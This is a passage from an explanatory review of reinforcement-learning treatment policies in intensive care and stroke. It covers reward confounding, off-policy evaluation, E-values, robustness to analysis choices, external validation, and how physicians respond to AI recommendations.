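With a mixed reward, a policy's value also can't be converted into deaths without knowing the weights. The policy beat the doctors by 31 points overall, but that figure has no clinical meaning by itself, so Kalimouttou and colleagues also estimated mortality. At each hour, patients whose doctors agreed with the policy had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

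That result depended on the choice of weights. When all five components had equal weight, it was no longer statistically significant. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 also weakened it, to an odds ratio of 0.91 with an interval that included 1. Clinicians have no agreed way to weigh a point of lactate against a death, so a finding that depends on one particular set of weights is fragile.

### When survival was not the goal

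Even 90-day survival is the wrong measure for some patients. If a patient and her family have chosen comfort care, a peaceful death is the outcome they asked for, but it still receives a reward of −100.

Removing these patients altogether can also make a treatment look better than it is, because families often choose comfort care after treatment has failed. Suppose 100 patients in deep shock receive the highest vasopressor dose and 40 die, 25 of them after a switch to comfort care. If researchers remove those 25, mortality on the dose falls from 40% to 20% (15 of 75).

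A sounder approach is to remove only patients who chose comfort care before the first modelled decision. For those who chose it later, researchers could end the course at the comfort care order and separately estimate how the patient would have done with continued treatment. That estimate is uncertain because few such patients continue treatment. Survival also doesn't measure how well people live afterwards. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on survivors' long-term mental or physical function.

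### A stroke policy that seemed to beat doctors

A reward can measure the right outcome and still mostly reflect how ill the patient was at the start. Kihun Rhee's *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examines this problem in 44,894 patients from a South Korean stroke registry covering 20 hospitals. Its treatment policy chooses among six drug combinations to prevent further clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The outcome, measured three months later, is the patient's score on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

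The standard reward divides the Rankin score by six and makes it negative, then subtracts 0.3 for death or adds 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. It can also include a small reward for improvement in the first 24 hours, but about 80% of patients lacked that measurement. A second version subtracts another 0.2 if the patient's stroke symptoms worsened markedly within 72 hours.

With the second version, FQE estimated the learned policy's value at 0.0101 above the doctors', a difference that looked statistically significant (p = 0.0002). One grade on the Rankin scale is worth 0.167, so the gain was tiny, about 0.06 of a grade per patient.

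#### Subtracting what was expected anyway

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 baseline measurements that excluded the treatments. It explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The adjusted reward is

r = −(actual score − predicted score) / 6.

In an invented example, one patient has a mild stroke, a predicted score of 1 and an actual score of 1. Another has a severe stroke, a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3. Without the bonus and penalties, the unadjusted rewards are −0.17 and −0.50, so the first patient's treatment looks much better. The adjusted rewards are 0 and +0.17, so the second patient's result now counts as better because she did better than predicted.

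Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way, by subtracting the predicted probability of early worsening. With both adjustments, the estimated gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

| Final reward | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard | Unadjusted | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
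| Adjusted | None | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Adjusted | Unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted | Adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year score, unadjusted | None | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year score, adjusted | None | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The fourth row shows why the paper attributes 218.6% of the change to confounding in the final reward. Adjusting the final reward alone lowered the estimate by 0.0167, to well below zero. Adjusting the penalty as well then raised it by 0.0090, so the first change is more than twice the net fall of 0.0076.

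#### What the fall in value means

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, because the outcome used as a reward carries information about the patient's severity. But a reward that includes prognosis isn't necessarily biased. The predicted score depends only on the patient's condition before treatment. Subtracting it should therefore change the value of every policy by the same constant c, and

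(V_policy + c) − (V_doctors + c) = V_policy − V_doctors.

A large change in the gain after the adjustment suggests that FQE had not fully accounted for how ill the patients were. If it had, the adjustment would not have changed the gain.

A likely reason is that the policy's state left out the classified cause of the stroke, which influences both the choice of drug and the patient's recovery. The state used only 421 variables, while the prediction model used 743. A clot from the heart, for example, usually calls for an anticoagulant. If the policy favoured drugs that doctors tended to give to patients with a better outlook, it would seem to improve outcomes. This is ordinary confounding, which the adjusted reward helped to reveal.

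Two other changes could have lowered the estimate. First, besides adjusting for prognosis, the adjusted reward drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. The one-year comparison avoids this problem because neither version of the reward has those extras, and there the gain disappeared completely. Second, Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, so the comparison changes both the policy and the measure of its success. Scoring one fixed policy with both rewards would separate the two effects.

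The adjusted result shows that the apparent gain was too uncertain to support a claim of better care. It doesn't show that the policy is useless, because the confidence interval extends to +0.0075, which includes the +0.0069 found with the standard reward.

### Why the E-value missed it

An *E-value* expresses how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

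E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for their vasopressin policy. It follows from the odds ratio of 0.81 by a common approximation for frequent outcomes, which uses the square root of 1/0.81, or 1.11, as the risk ratio. A factor that made agreement with the policy 1.46 times as likely, and reduced the risk of death by the same factor, could produce the whole association. (The paper describes a factor that increases both agreement and mortality, but that would make the policy look worse.)

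Decisions to limit life support might be a strong enough confounder to explain why patients died more often when their doctors disagreed with the policy. Patients with such decisions die far more often, and their doctors may withhold vasopressin. The policy recommended vasopressin for most patients, so doctors who withheld it usually disagreed with the policy. The patient variables described in the study do not include these decisions.

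Rhee's gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems to rule out almost any unrecorded factor as the explanation. Rhee argues that the E-value did not reveal the problem because it covers only unrecorded factors, and stroke severity was recorded. This is a fair point, because an E-value depends on the analysis having adjusted properly for everything recorded, and here it apparently had not.

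The E-value itself is also misleading. A difference in policy value is not a risk ratio, so Rhee used exp(gain / standard error) in its place and acknowledged that this is non-standard. The same gain therefore produces a larger E-value when it is estimated more precisely. Counting the 15 rounds of evaluation as three independent results gives an E-value of 18, counting them as five gives 36, and counting them as 15 gives 302. A larger registry would raise the E-value further, although adding patients does not reduce confounding.

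A standard approximation for continuous outcomes divides the gain by the outcome's standard deviation instead. Rankin scores in the registry had a standard deviation of 1.7, or 0.283 on the reward's scale. The gain is then 0.036 standard deviations, the risk ratio is exp(0.91 × 0.036) ≈ 1.03, and the E-value is about 1.2. By this calculation, even a weak unrecorded factor could explain the gain, so a conventional E-value would have been a warning.

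### Scoring a policy with the numbers that chose it

The direct Q-values in the stroke study were 5 to 131 times as high as the FQE estimates, mainly because the algorithm chooses the treatment with the highest estimate and then reports that same estimate as the policy's value.

Suppose six treatments are equally good, with a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the six estimates will average about 0.063. With two decisions, the errors can add up to roughly twice that, or 12 times the largest three-month gain in the stroke study. FQE avoids this because it doesn't pick the highest estimate again. When it is run on patients not used in training, the errors that made the policy's chosen treatments look better no longer raise the policy's estimated value.

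The ratios need careful interpretation because dividing by an FQE estimate close to zero can turn a modest error into a huge factor. Rhee also speculates that published improvements of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE. That calculation divides by roughly the largest factor observed, whereas dividing by 5 would leave 0.02 to 0.06. The calculation also doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, whose published value came from weighted importance sampling.

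### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned the study's experience into six checks for anyone who claims that a learned policy beats doctors.

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report FQE, and do not rely on direct Q-values if they are at least twice as high | 5 to 131 times as high |
| 2 | Use importance sampling only if the effective sample is at least 10% of patients | 0.21% |
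| 3 | Calculate an E-value for unrecorded factors | 18.37, by the non-standard formula |
| 4 | Subtract the expected outcome from the reward and evaluate again | Gain no longer significant |
| 5 | Compare the result with methods outside reinforcement learning | No clear benefit |
| 6 | Check whether differences between subgroups persist | Differences by severity persisted, differences between hospitals did not |

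The fourth step is the most useful addition to the checks in earlier sections, because it takes little work and can reveal a failure that a confidence interval does not show. The third step needs a conventional formula before anyone relies on it.

For the fifth step, Rhee compared predicted outcomes with and without a statin. After the adjustment, the apparent benefit of statins fell by 75%, to about 0.05 of a Rankin grade. Disability at three months largely reflects the damage from the first stroke, so it may be a poor reward for these drugs even without confounding. Their main purpose is to prevent further strokes, which another analysis measured directly. None of its comparisons showed a significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery). Patients on anticoagulants appeared to have more recurrences of any kind, which Rhee attributes to confounding, so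 this analysis is not a reliable benchmark either.

Rhee applied the checklist to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician paper, and found that none reported FQE or the last three steps. These omissions don't show that the studies' results are wrong. The checklist comes from the one registry on which Rhee tried it, and nobody has tested whether policies that pass it do better in practice.

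The registry is also an unusual setting for reinforcement learning. It has only two decision steps, and 98.3% of the state variables hardly change between them, so the policy has little to learn about sequences of treatment. The hospitals are specialist centres that follow guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, already received anticoagulants, so there may be less room for improvement than elsewhere.

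The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, because the prediction model learns from treated patients and its predictions already include part of what treatment usually achieves. Rhee added known statin effects to simulated outcomes and recovered about 73% of their size after the adjustment. Correcting for this 27% loss raises the estimate with an adjusted final reward from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still not significant. The correction assumes that treatment helps all patients equally and that the loss is the same for the policy's other drug choices.

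In sepsis, the same adjustment would subtract each patient's expected survival, predicted from measurements at admission. This would help account for how ill patients were on arrival, but doctors also change doses as patients get better or worse over the following days. A prediction that used measurements from those days would include the effects of earlier doses, so subtracting it could remove the benefit the reward is supposed to measure.

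## Do the recommendations survive a repeat of the analysis?

Researchers who learn a policy from patient records make many choices that medical knowledge does not determine, such as how many groups to sort patients into or how long a time step should be. If two equally defensible analyses recommend different doses for the same patient, the records are not enough to choose the dose, even if both policies have a high estimated value. Researchers can check for such disagreements without new patients by repeating the analysis with different choices.

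Stable recommendations can still be wrong. A policy of never treating anyone would stay the same in every repeat, and a bias from confounding can persist too. But Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that if a policy is robust to choices made in the analysis, its remaining errors probably come from the usual biases of observational research, which medical experts are better placed to judge.

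### Regrouping the same patients

In their 2018 sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy that chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Their clustering algorithm, k-means, starts from random positions, so they repeated the process four times from new starts. The repeats matched the original run on only 26% of treatment choices (plus or minus 5 percentage points). When they used 200 clusters instead, agreement with the original run fell to 14% (plus or minus 2).

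If two unrelated policies each recommended all 25 combinations equally often, they would agree 4% of the time. But chance agreement depends on how often each policy recommends each treatment:

C = Σ p(a) × q(a),

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of recommendations that go to treatment a under the two policies. If both policies gave half of their recommendations to the same combination and spread the rest evenly, C would be 26%, the same as the observed agreement. With 35% on one combination, C would be 14%. The clustering results are therefore somewhere between several times better than chance and no better at all, and only the frequencies of the recommendations could show which. Either way, most recommendations changed when nothing about the patients had.

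Small samples explain part of this. The cohort had about 250,000 four-hour steps, which is an average of 2,500 per cluster and 100 for each treatment in a cluster. A death rate of 20% estimated from 100 independent cases has a standard error of four percentage points, and the algorithm picks the best of up to 25 such estimates. Moving a few patients between clusters can easily change which treatment it recommends. Doubling the number of clusters halves the average number of records behind each estimate.

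The AI Clinician's clusters were even smaller, with roughly 260 training decisions in each. Its developers built 500 candidate policies from different clusterings, so researchers could test stability by counting how many of these policies recommend the same dose for a given patient.

### Other choices that change the advice

Lu and colleagues varied several choices at once, using 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and a neural-network form of Q-learning. Their baseline policy used one-hour steps and a summary of each patient's history, including earlier doses.

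Lu and colleagues found that leaving out earlier doses made the policy recommend a vasopressor at every step. They suggest that doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot of treatment, and that such patients do worse if they receive more. Without the earlier doses, a model cannot account for this and overestimates the benefit of heavy treatment. This is a strong argument for including them, but Ren and Liao left them out because they thought including them made the model copy treatment withdrawal. Both choices are defensible, so a study needs to try each.

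Other changes had no clinical rationale. The researchers summarised patients' histories with two similar types of neural network, LSTM and GRU, and the GRU-based policy gave fluids significantly more often than the LSTM-based one. Lengthening the steps to four hours led to more high vasopressor doses with LSTM, but more high fluid doses with GRU. Even with every setting fixed, different random starting weights produced policies with noticeably different vasopressor use but similar estimated values, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one of these policies over another. Using longer-term rewards increased the variation between runs.

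These comparisons probably understate the disagreement, because Lu and colleagues compared how often each policy recommended each dose across all patients. Two policies could each recommend a vasopressor at 40% of time steps but never for the same patient at the same time.

### What a four-hour step hides

The length of a time step affects what the policy can learn about cause and effect. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 75 mmHg until 9:00, when it drops to 50. The doctor starts norepinephrine at 9:15, and by 10:00 the pressure is back at 75. If a time step runs from 8:00 to 12:00, all of this happens within it.

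If researchers use that window for both the state and the treatment, the average pressure is close to normal, and the doctor seems to have given a vasopressor to someone who hardly needed it. If they take the state from the previous window, it can't include readings taken after the dose. But the doctor now seems to have treated a pressure of 75, and the drop to 50 appears in the next state, as if it followed the drug.

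Frost and colleagues measured this second error in intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. They paired glucose readings with the insulin rate changes that followed them. When both fell in the same time window, grouping the data reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, and the problem grew with wider windows. Averaging also hid episodes of dangerously high or low glucose. Sepsis data on vasopressors may well have the same problem, because blood pressure can change faster than glucose. Of the 50 studies in their review, 43 had resampled time in some way.

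Lu and colleagues avoided the reversal by ending a window at the moment of treatment. In the example, the state would then include the drop to 50, and the recovery would belong to the next state. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions and using a learning method that accounts for their length. In their diabetes simulator, policies trained on data filled in at fixed ten-minute intervals did worse than those trained on the original timings, possibly because the filling-in split one long infusion into a dozen separate decisions, each with its own chance of error.

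Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, conceded in 2019 that its four-hour time step "is quite coarse". They defended it as an initial trade-off between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes, and said that later versions might use shorter steps. They also argued that systems which respond quickly to falling blood pressure only automate existing guidelines, and do not show how much fluid a patient needs or when to start a vasopressor. The available data do limit the choice of step, since many laboratory values arrive only a few times a day. However, a system that recommends vasopressor doses has to represent the drugs' effects, and norepinephrine raises blood pressure within minutes. Four hours was a reasonable place to start, but the defence provides no evidence that the recommended doses would be similar with another step length.

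### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

In November 2025, Sun and Tang released the first controlled comparison of time-step lengths for sepsis treatment policies. They used the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III for steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and adjusted the fluid levels to the step length. For each length they trained policies with batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts choices to treatments that resemble the doctors'. One version used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour based on similar patients, while the other learned the estimate with a neural network during training.

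A policy that decides every hour and one that decides every eight hours cannot be compared fairly on different data, so Sun and Tang tested each policy on all four versions of the test set. When the data had shorter time steps than the policy, they held each dose for the policy's full step. When the data had longer time steps, the policy chose a dose at the start of each window and repeated it, because the data no longer contained the states in between.

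Survival earned 100 points and death none, with no discounting in the evaluation, so the values can be read as percentages of patients who survive. The doctors' value was 94.1. These are the results for the version with the fixed estimate:

| Step length in training | Value on hourly data | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
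| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang prefer the one- and two-hour steps, giving less weight to the 97.6 because of its small effective sample. But the other samples are small too. Among 47 equally weighted patients, one death accounts for about two points, so the three-point gap between the two-hour and eight-hour policies on hourly data amounts to one or two deaths. Their confidence intervals overlap (94.1 to 98.0 and 91.6 to 96.4). The neural-network version reversed the order, with 93.8 for two hours and 96.4 for eight, though the eight-hour policy had an effective sample of only 16.

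The table also shows that effective sample sizes are much smaller on hourly data, because each stay contains more decisions. Hourly steps may describe treatment better but leave researchers less able to evaluate the result.

On four-hour data, the policies trained with one-, two- and four-hour steps look almost identical, and Sun and Tang infer that they behave similarly there. This is more reassuring than the finding by Lu and colleagues that moving from one-hour to four-hour steps increased vasopressor use by 40%. Sun and Tang's policies may be steadier because they were restricted to treatments like the doctors', although the two studies differ in many other ways. The four-hour test also prevents the policies with shorter steps from changing a dose within each four-hour window, where they would be expected to differ. Sun and Tang report values and overall dose frequencies, but not how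 often two policies recommend the same dose for the same patient, so it remains unclear whether step length changes an individual's treatment.

### Taking a policy to another hospital

Hospitals differ in their patients, their doctors' habits and the way staff record care. Differences in record-keeping can be a large obstacle to testing a policy at a new hospital. When Komorowski and colleagues prepared the multi-hospital eRI data for the AI Clinician, they found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions, and they excluded hospitals whose records looked unreliable. They also used the first 72 hours after admission, whereas the MIMIC-III data were centred on the onset of sepsis. The external test therefore covered hospitals with records that looked reliable, and patients at a somewhat different stage of illness.

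The more recent *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* also evaluated its policy on data from 571 patients at a Beijing hospital. The researchers left the language model that proposes treatments unchanged but refitted the evaluation models and the part that chooses among the proposals. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, the policy's estimated advantage over doctors was 0.214 on MIMIC-III (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300) and 0.058 in Beijing (−0.043 to 0.172).

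The two figures are not directly comparable. Mortality was 34% in Beijing and 15% in the MIMIC-III test group, and the Beijing policy chose only a vasopressor level, not fluids. The larger figure is also suspicious because it implies roughly 11 more survivors per 100 patients in a group where only 15 per 100 died. In Beijing, a random policy had the same estimated value as the doctors, 0.330. The researchers had adjusted all the policies there to keep them closer to recorded practice, which may have removed much of the difference between them. Because this evaluation could not distinguish the doctors' choices from random ones, it provides little evidence about whether the policy transferred well.

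Ren and Liao's test on MIMIC-IV, which they describe as external validation, covers later patients and newer records more than a new setting, because MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III and overlaps it in time. The vasopressin policy from the previous section had a stronger test, because its developers evaluated it at hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. Peculiarities of the California records alone therefore can't explain its apparent benefit there, but a bias common to American hospitals still could, such as the effect of decisions to limit life support. *ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, notes that the apparent benefit was larger than randomised trials would suggest. In those trials, which did not test this policy's timing, drugs of this type reduced the risk of death by about 5%, with an interval that included no effect.

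Results on another hospital's records also cannot show what happens once doctors there start following the policy. Zhao points out that a policy's actions lead patients into new states, where its model may be unreliable, and that this risk is greatest for policies that differ most from current practice. He recommends testing policies across hospitals and across changes in staffing, protocols, record systems and available treatments. For example, a policy that depends on hourly dose changes may fail on a ward where a nurse can adjust the drug only every few hours.

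### Which disagreements matter?

An agreement rate counts every mismatch equally. Sun and Tang divide vasopressor doses into levels at 0.08, 0.20 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doses of 0.19 and 0.21 therefore count as a disagreement, although few clinicians would care about the difference. Doses of 0.5 and 1.5 count as agreement because both are in the top level.

Small differences in dose can also matter when they trigger another decision. In *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026), the vasopressin policy favoured adding the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20, compared with 0.37 in practice. Both doses fall in the same level on Sun and Tang's scale, but the policy would have given vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as doctors did.

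Researchers could make such differences visible by giving the same test patients to each repeat of an analysis and sorting the pairs of recommendations by how far apart they are. This invented example shows two pairs of analyses that both have 26% exact agreement:

| Recommendations for the same patient | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Same levels of both drugs | 26% | 26% |
| One level apart on one drug, same decision on whether to give a vasopressor | 60% | 14% |
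| Further apart, same decision on whether to give a vasopressor | 10% | 20% |
| Only one analysis gives a vasopressor | 4% | 40% |

Pair A mostly disagrees about fine adjustments. Pair B disagrees about whether two patients in five need a vasopressor at all, and its 60% agreement on that question is less impressive than it sounds. The AI Clinician recommended no vasopressor 70% of the time, and two unrelated policies with that habit would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

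κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement. For Pair B, if both policies have that habit, κ is (0.60 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.05, barely above zero. Reporting the same figures separately for mild and severe illness would show whether easy cases account for most of the agreement. The dose differences that count as important should come from clinicians, before anyone sees the results.

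Two doses may have similar estimated values because they work equally well, or because the records contain too little information to tell them apart, so similar estimates alone don't show that the doses are equivalent. If estimated survival is 80% with one dose and 81% with the other, with an uncertainty of ten points each way, the doses could still differ enough to matter to patients.

Lu and colleagues suggest that clinicians and epidemiologists examine only the recommendations on which many versions of an analysis agree. A system could then withhold the rest. This would remove advice that depends on a random start, but not errors that all versions share. In their own study, the LSTM and GRU policies both recommended vasopressors for patients with low SOFA scores five to seven times as often as doctors gave them, which Lu and colleagues regard as a sign that the models had not properly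 accounted for how ill patients were.

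## What happens when clinicians are shown the recommendations?

Researchers can test a policy's recommendations in several ways without using them to treat real patients. Experts can rate the recommended treatments. Unlike a count of how often the policy matches recorded decisions, a rating lets an expert object to a dose that doctors commonly give. Clinicians can also treat simulated patients with the policy's advice, so that researchers see how it changes their prescriptions. Finally, a hospital can run the system on current patients in *shadow mode*, where the treating doctors do not see the recommendations, to test whether it works on live hospital data.

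### A policy small enough to read

No expert can review separate recommendations for 750 states, let alone everything a neural network might recommend. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a policy that clinicians could inspect in full. Using 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, they looked for groups of similar patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg whose doctors had chosen different treatments. They kept only groups in which more than ten patients had received each of at least two treatments. This reduced 102,844 hourly time points to 19 *decision regions*.

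In each region the policy chooses no treatment, fluids, a vasopressor, or both. Everywhere else it follows the doctors' usual practice. This overlap with usual practice keeps the effective sample size high, as it did for the diuretic policy that copied doctors in most states. The effective sample size is 705 to 785 for the learned policies, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

Zhang and colleagues learned three policies, with rewards based on blood pressure, predicted risk of death and survival, and checked their recommendations against the average patient in each region. In one region, blood pressure was only slightly low and the other measurements looked normal. Doctors tended to give a vasopressor, but two of the policies recommended no treatment, which the team found reasonable. In another region, patients had already received large doses of vasopressors and fluid and needed a lot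 of oxygen. The policies tended to recommend more of both treatments, although extra fluid could enter the lungs, so the team flagged this advice for further investigation.

For the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may see no way to save these patients, so the algorithm learns that treatment makes little difference. But the bias against aggressive treatment that affected Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policy could also explain this advice. Inspecting the policies revealed the strange advice but not its cause. Some of the estimates may also depend on as few as 11 patients.

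### Good results overall, worse results in complex cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated one system on patient records and then with physicians. Every four hours, the system finds the 100 recorded cases most similar to the patient, calculates the in-hospital death rate after each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. It doesn't use reinforcement learning. The treatments combine four options for fluid balance (none, up to a litre of fluid, more than a litre, or a diuretic) with no vasopressor, one, or several.

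Some problems from earlier sections also apply here. A hundred cases spread over 12 treatments leave about eight for each. Doctors also reduce vasopressors when a patient is recovering, so a low death rate after a reduction may reflect the recovery. One recommendation shown to physicians was to "stop IV fluids and wean all vasopressors", labelled as carrying a low risk of death.

Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients kept out of training estimated the system's value at 2.97 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61, p = 0.003). The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, plus small amounts for changes in the SOFA score. Preventing a death is therefore worth 30 points, and a gain of 2.97 means about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards. A gain this large is a reason for suspicion, as it was with the AI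 Clinician.

The formula also weights each time step by how well treatment had matched the advice up to then, but it counts all rewards from later steps, when doctors may have departed from the advice. The estimate therefore describes following the advice for a while and then returning to usual care.

The researchers repeated the comparison in four overlapping groups of complex cases:

| Patients with | Share of the cohort | System's value minus doctors' (95% interval) | Difference from other patients | p-value for that difference |
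|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems or types of test | 21% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 | 0.026 |
| Widely differing treatment options | 40% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 | 0.026 |
| Many treatment options | 16% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 | 0.09 |
| A SOFA score of 10 or more | 26% | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 | 0.94 |

The system's advantage was significantly smaller in the first two groups than among other patients. But every interval for the comparison with doctors includes zero, so the results do not show that the system was worse than doctors in any of the groups.

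Doctors may most want help with complex cases. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that clinicians were sceptical of AI advice on routine first steps in sepsis but more open to it on later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. Only five clinicians took part in that exercise.

### Six difficult patients and 228 physicians

Sivaraman and colleagues then wrote six vignettes based on complex cases from the same database. In one, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection arrives in intensive care with a blood pressure of 71/53 after a litre of fluid. She is slightly breathless, and her doctor can hear faint crackles in her lungs. More fluid might raise her blood pressure but might also worsen her breathing.

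Five critical-care physicians, each with at least 15 years' experience, scored every treatment option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). They did not see the system's advice. A decision counted as optimal if the treatment had the highest score for that patient. Each vignette had 14 to 16 options, one to four of them optimal.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 228 American critical-care physicians to one type of advice. Each physician saw that advice in all but one of four to six vignettes. The researchers also simulated what would have happened if physicians had always followed the advice.

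| Advice | Optimal decisions by physicians | Optimal decisions if they always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002), which was the only significant difference between pairs of groups. They also did better than physicians without advice, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The experiment therefore does not establish that the advice improved decisions. The researchers did not test the difference between 56.3% and the simulated 31.8%.

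They had originally planned to analyse the full seven-point scores. In that analysis, a single recommendation still beat options to avoid, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The 31.8% comes from only six recommendations, one per vignette, and means that the system chose an optimal treatment for about two of the six patients. One more success would have raised the figure by about 17 percentage points. The published interval of 28.8% to 34.5% does not include the uncertainty from using so few vignettes. Because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, the result also does not show how often the system is right in ordinary sepsis.

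Physicians also had information and options that the system lacked. The vignettes included scans and examination findings from the patients' notes, and physicians could choose a conditional plan, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. For the woman with the kidney infection, physicians who saw the single recommendation chose a conditional vasopressor 24 percentage points more often than those without advice.

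### Accepting, adapting and ignoring advice

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Of the decisions made by physicians who saw a recommendation, 56.3% were optimal, compared with the roughly 43% expected if they had copied the system about a quarter of the time and otherwise decided as usual (0.268 × 31.8% + 0.732 × 47.1%).

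Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the higher figure to what they call *advice adaptation*. They looked at treatments one step away from the recommended one, such as the same fluid plan with one more vasopressor. When the advice was poor, physicians chose these neighbouring treatments 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice (p = 0.09). When it was good, the share fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it (p = 0.003). With poor advice, neighbouring treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones, so a bad recommendation may still have moved some physicians towards a better treatment.

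The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. They suggest that unexpected advice made physicians reconsider the patient, but only seven participants wrote that it had. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were also more likely to tick a box saying it had made them second-guess their plan.

An earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), found similar behaviour with advice from the AI Clinician. In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating real patient cases with the system's help. Some ignored the advice in every decision, while others accepted at least part of it every time. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, following some parts and changing or delaying others. Explanations made clinicians more confident and the system seem more useful, but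 did not appear to change how often clinicians agreed with it.

Clinicians may negotiate partly because a patient's outcome doesn't show whether the sepsis treatment was right. A radiologist can later learn whether a scan showed cancer, but a patient with sepsis may die after the best possible dose of fluid or survive a poor one. Clinicians must also choose two treatments at once and can revise both a few hours later, so they have little reason to accept or reject the advice as a whole.

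A policy's estimated value is harder to apply when doctors follow only part of a recommendation. A doctor might accept the AI Clinician's lower fluid dose but refuse its higher vasopressor dose, leaving the patient with less support than either the doctor's own plan or the policy's would have provided. The policy's value was calculated for patients who receive both recommended doses. To estimate the effect of the system in use, researchers need to know which parts doctors follow, and for which patients.

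### Would doctors stop a dangerous dose?

*Artificial advice* can also be used to test doctors' vigilance.

Researchers write the recommendations themselves, so they know which ones are unsafe. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 physicians this way in a simulated intensive care room at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis and prescribed hourly doses before and after seeing the recommendations.

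Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. For example, one unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

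Physicians stopped 29% of the 152 safe recommendations. The article reports that they stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe ones, but its separate figures for junior and senior physicians add up to 62, or 81.6%. By this count, physicians failed to stop 14 unsafe doses (18.4%). They asked for a senior or second opinion on eight of these and let the other six through. The 92% in the abstract includes those eight as well as the 62 they stopped.

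If 2% of a system's recommendations were unsafe, which is close to the AI Clinician's rate of hazardous decisions in the 2022 safety study, then 20 of every 1,000 would be unsafe. At an 18.4% miss rate, doctors would stop roughly 16 of those and miss four. They would also stop about 283 of the 980 safe ones, so only one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. If a patient received 18 recommendations over three days and the misses were independent, about one patient in 16 would get at least one unsafe dose.

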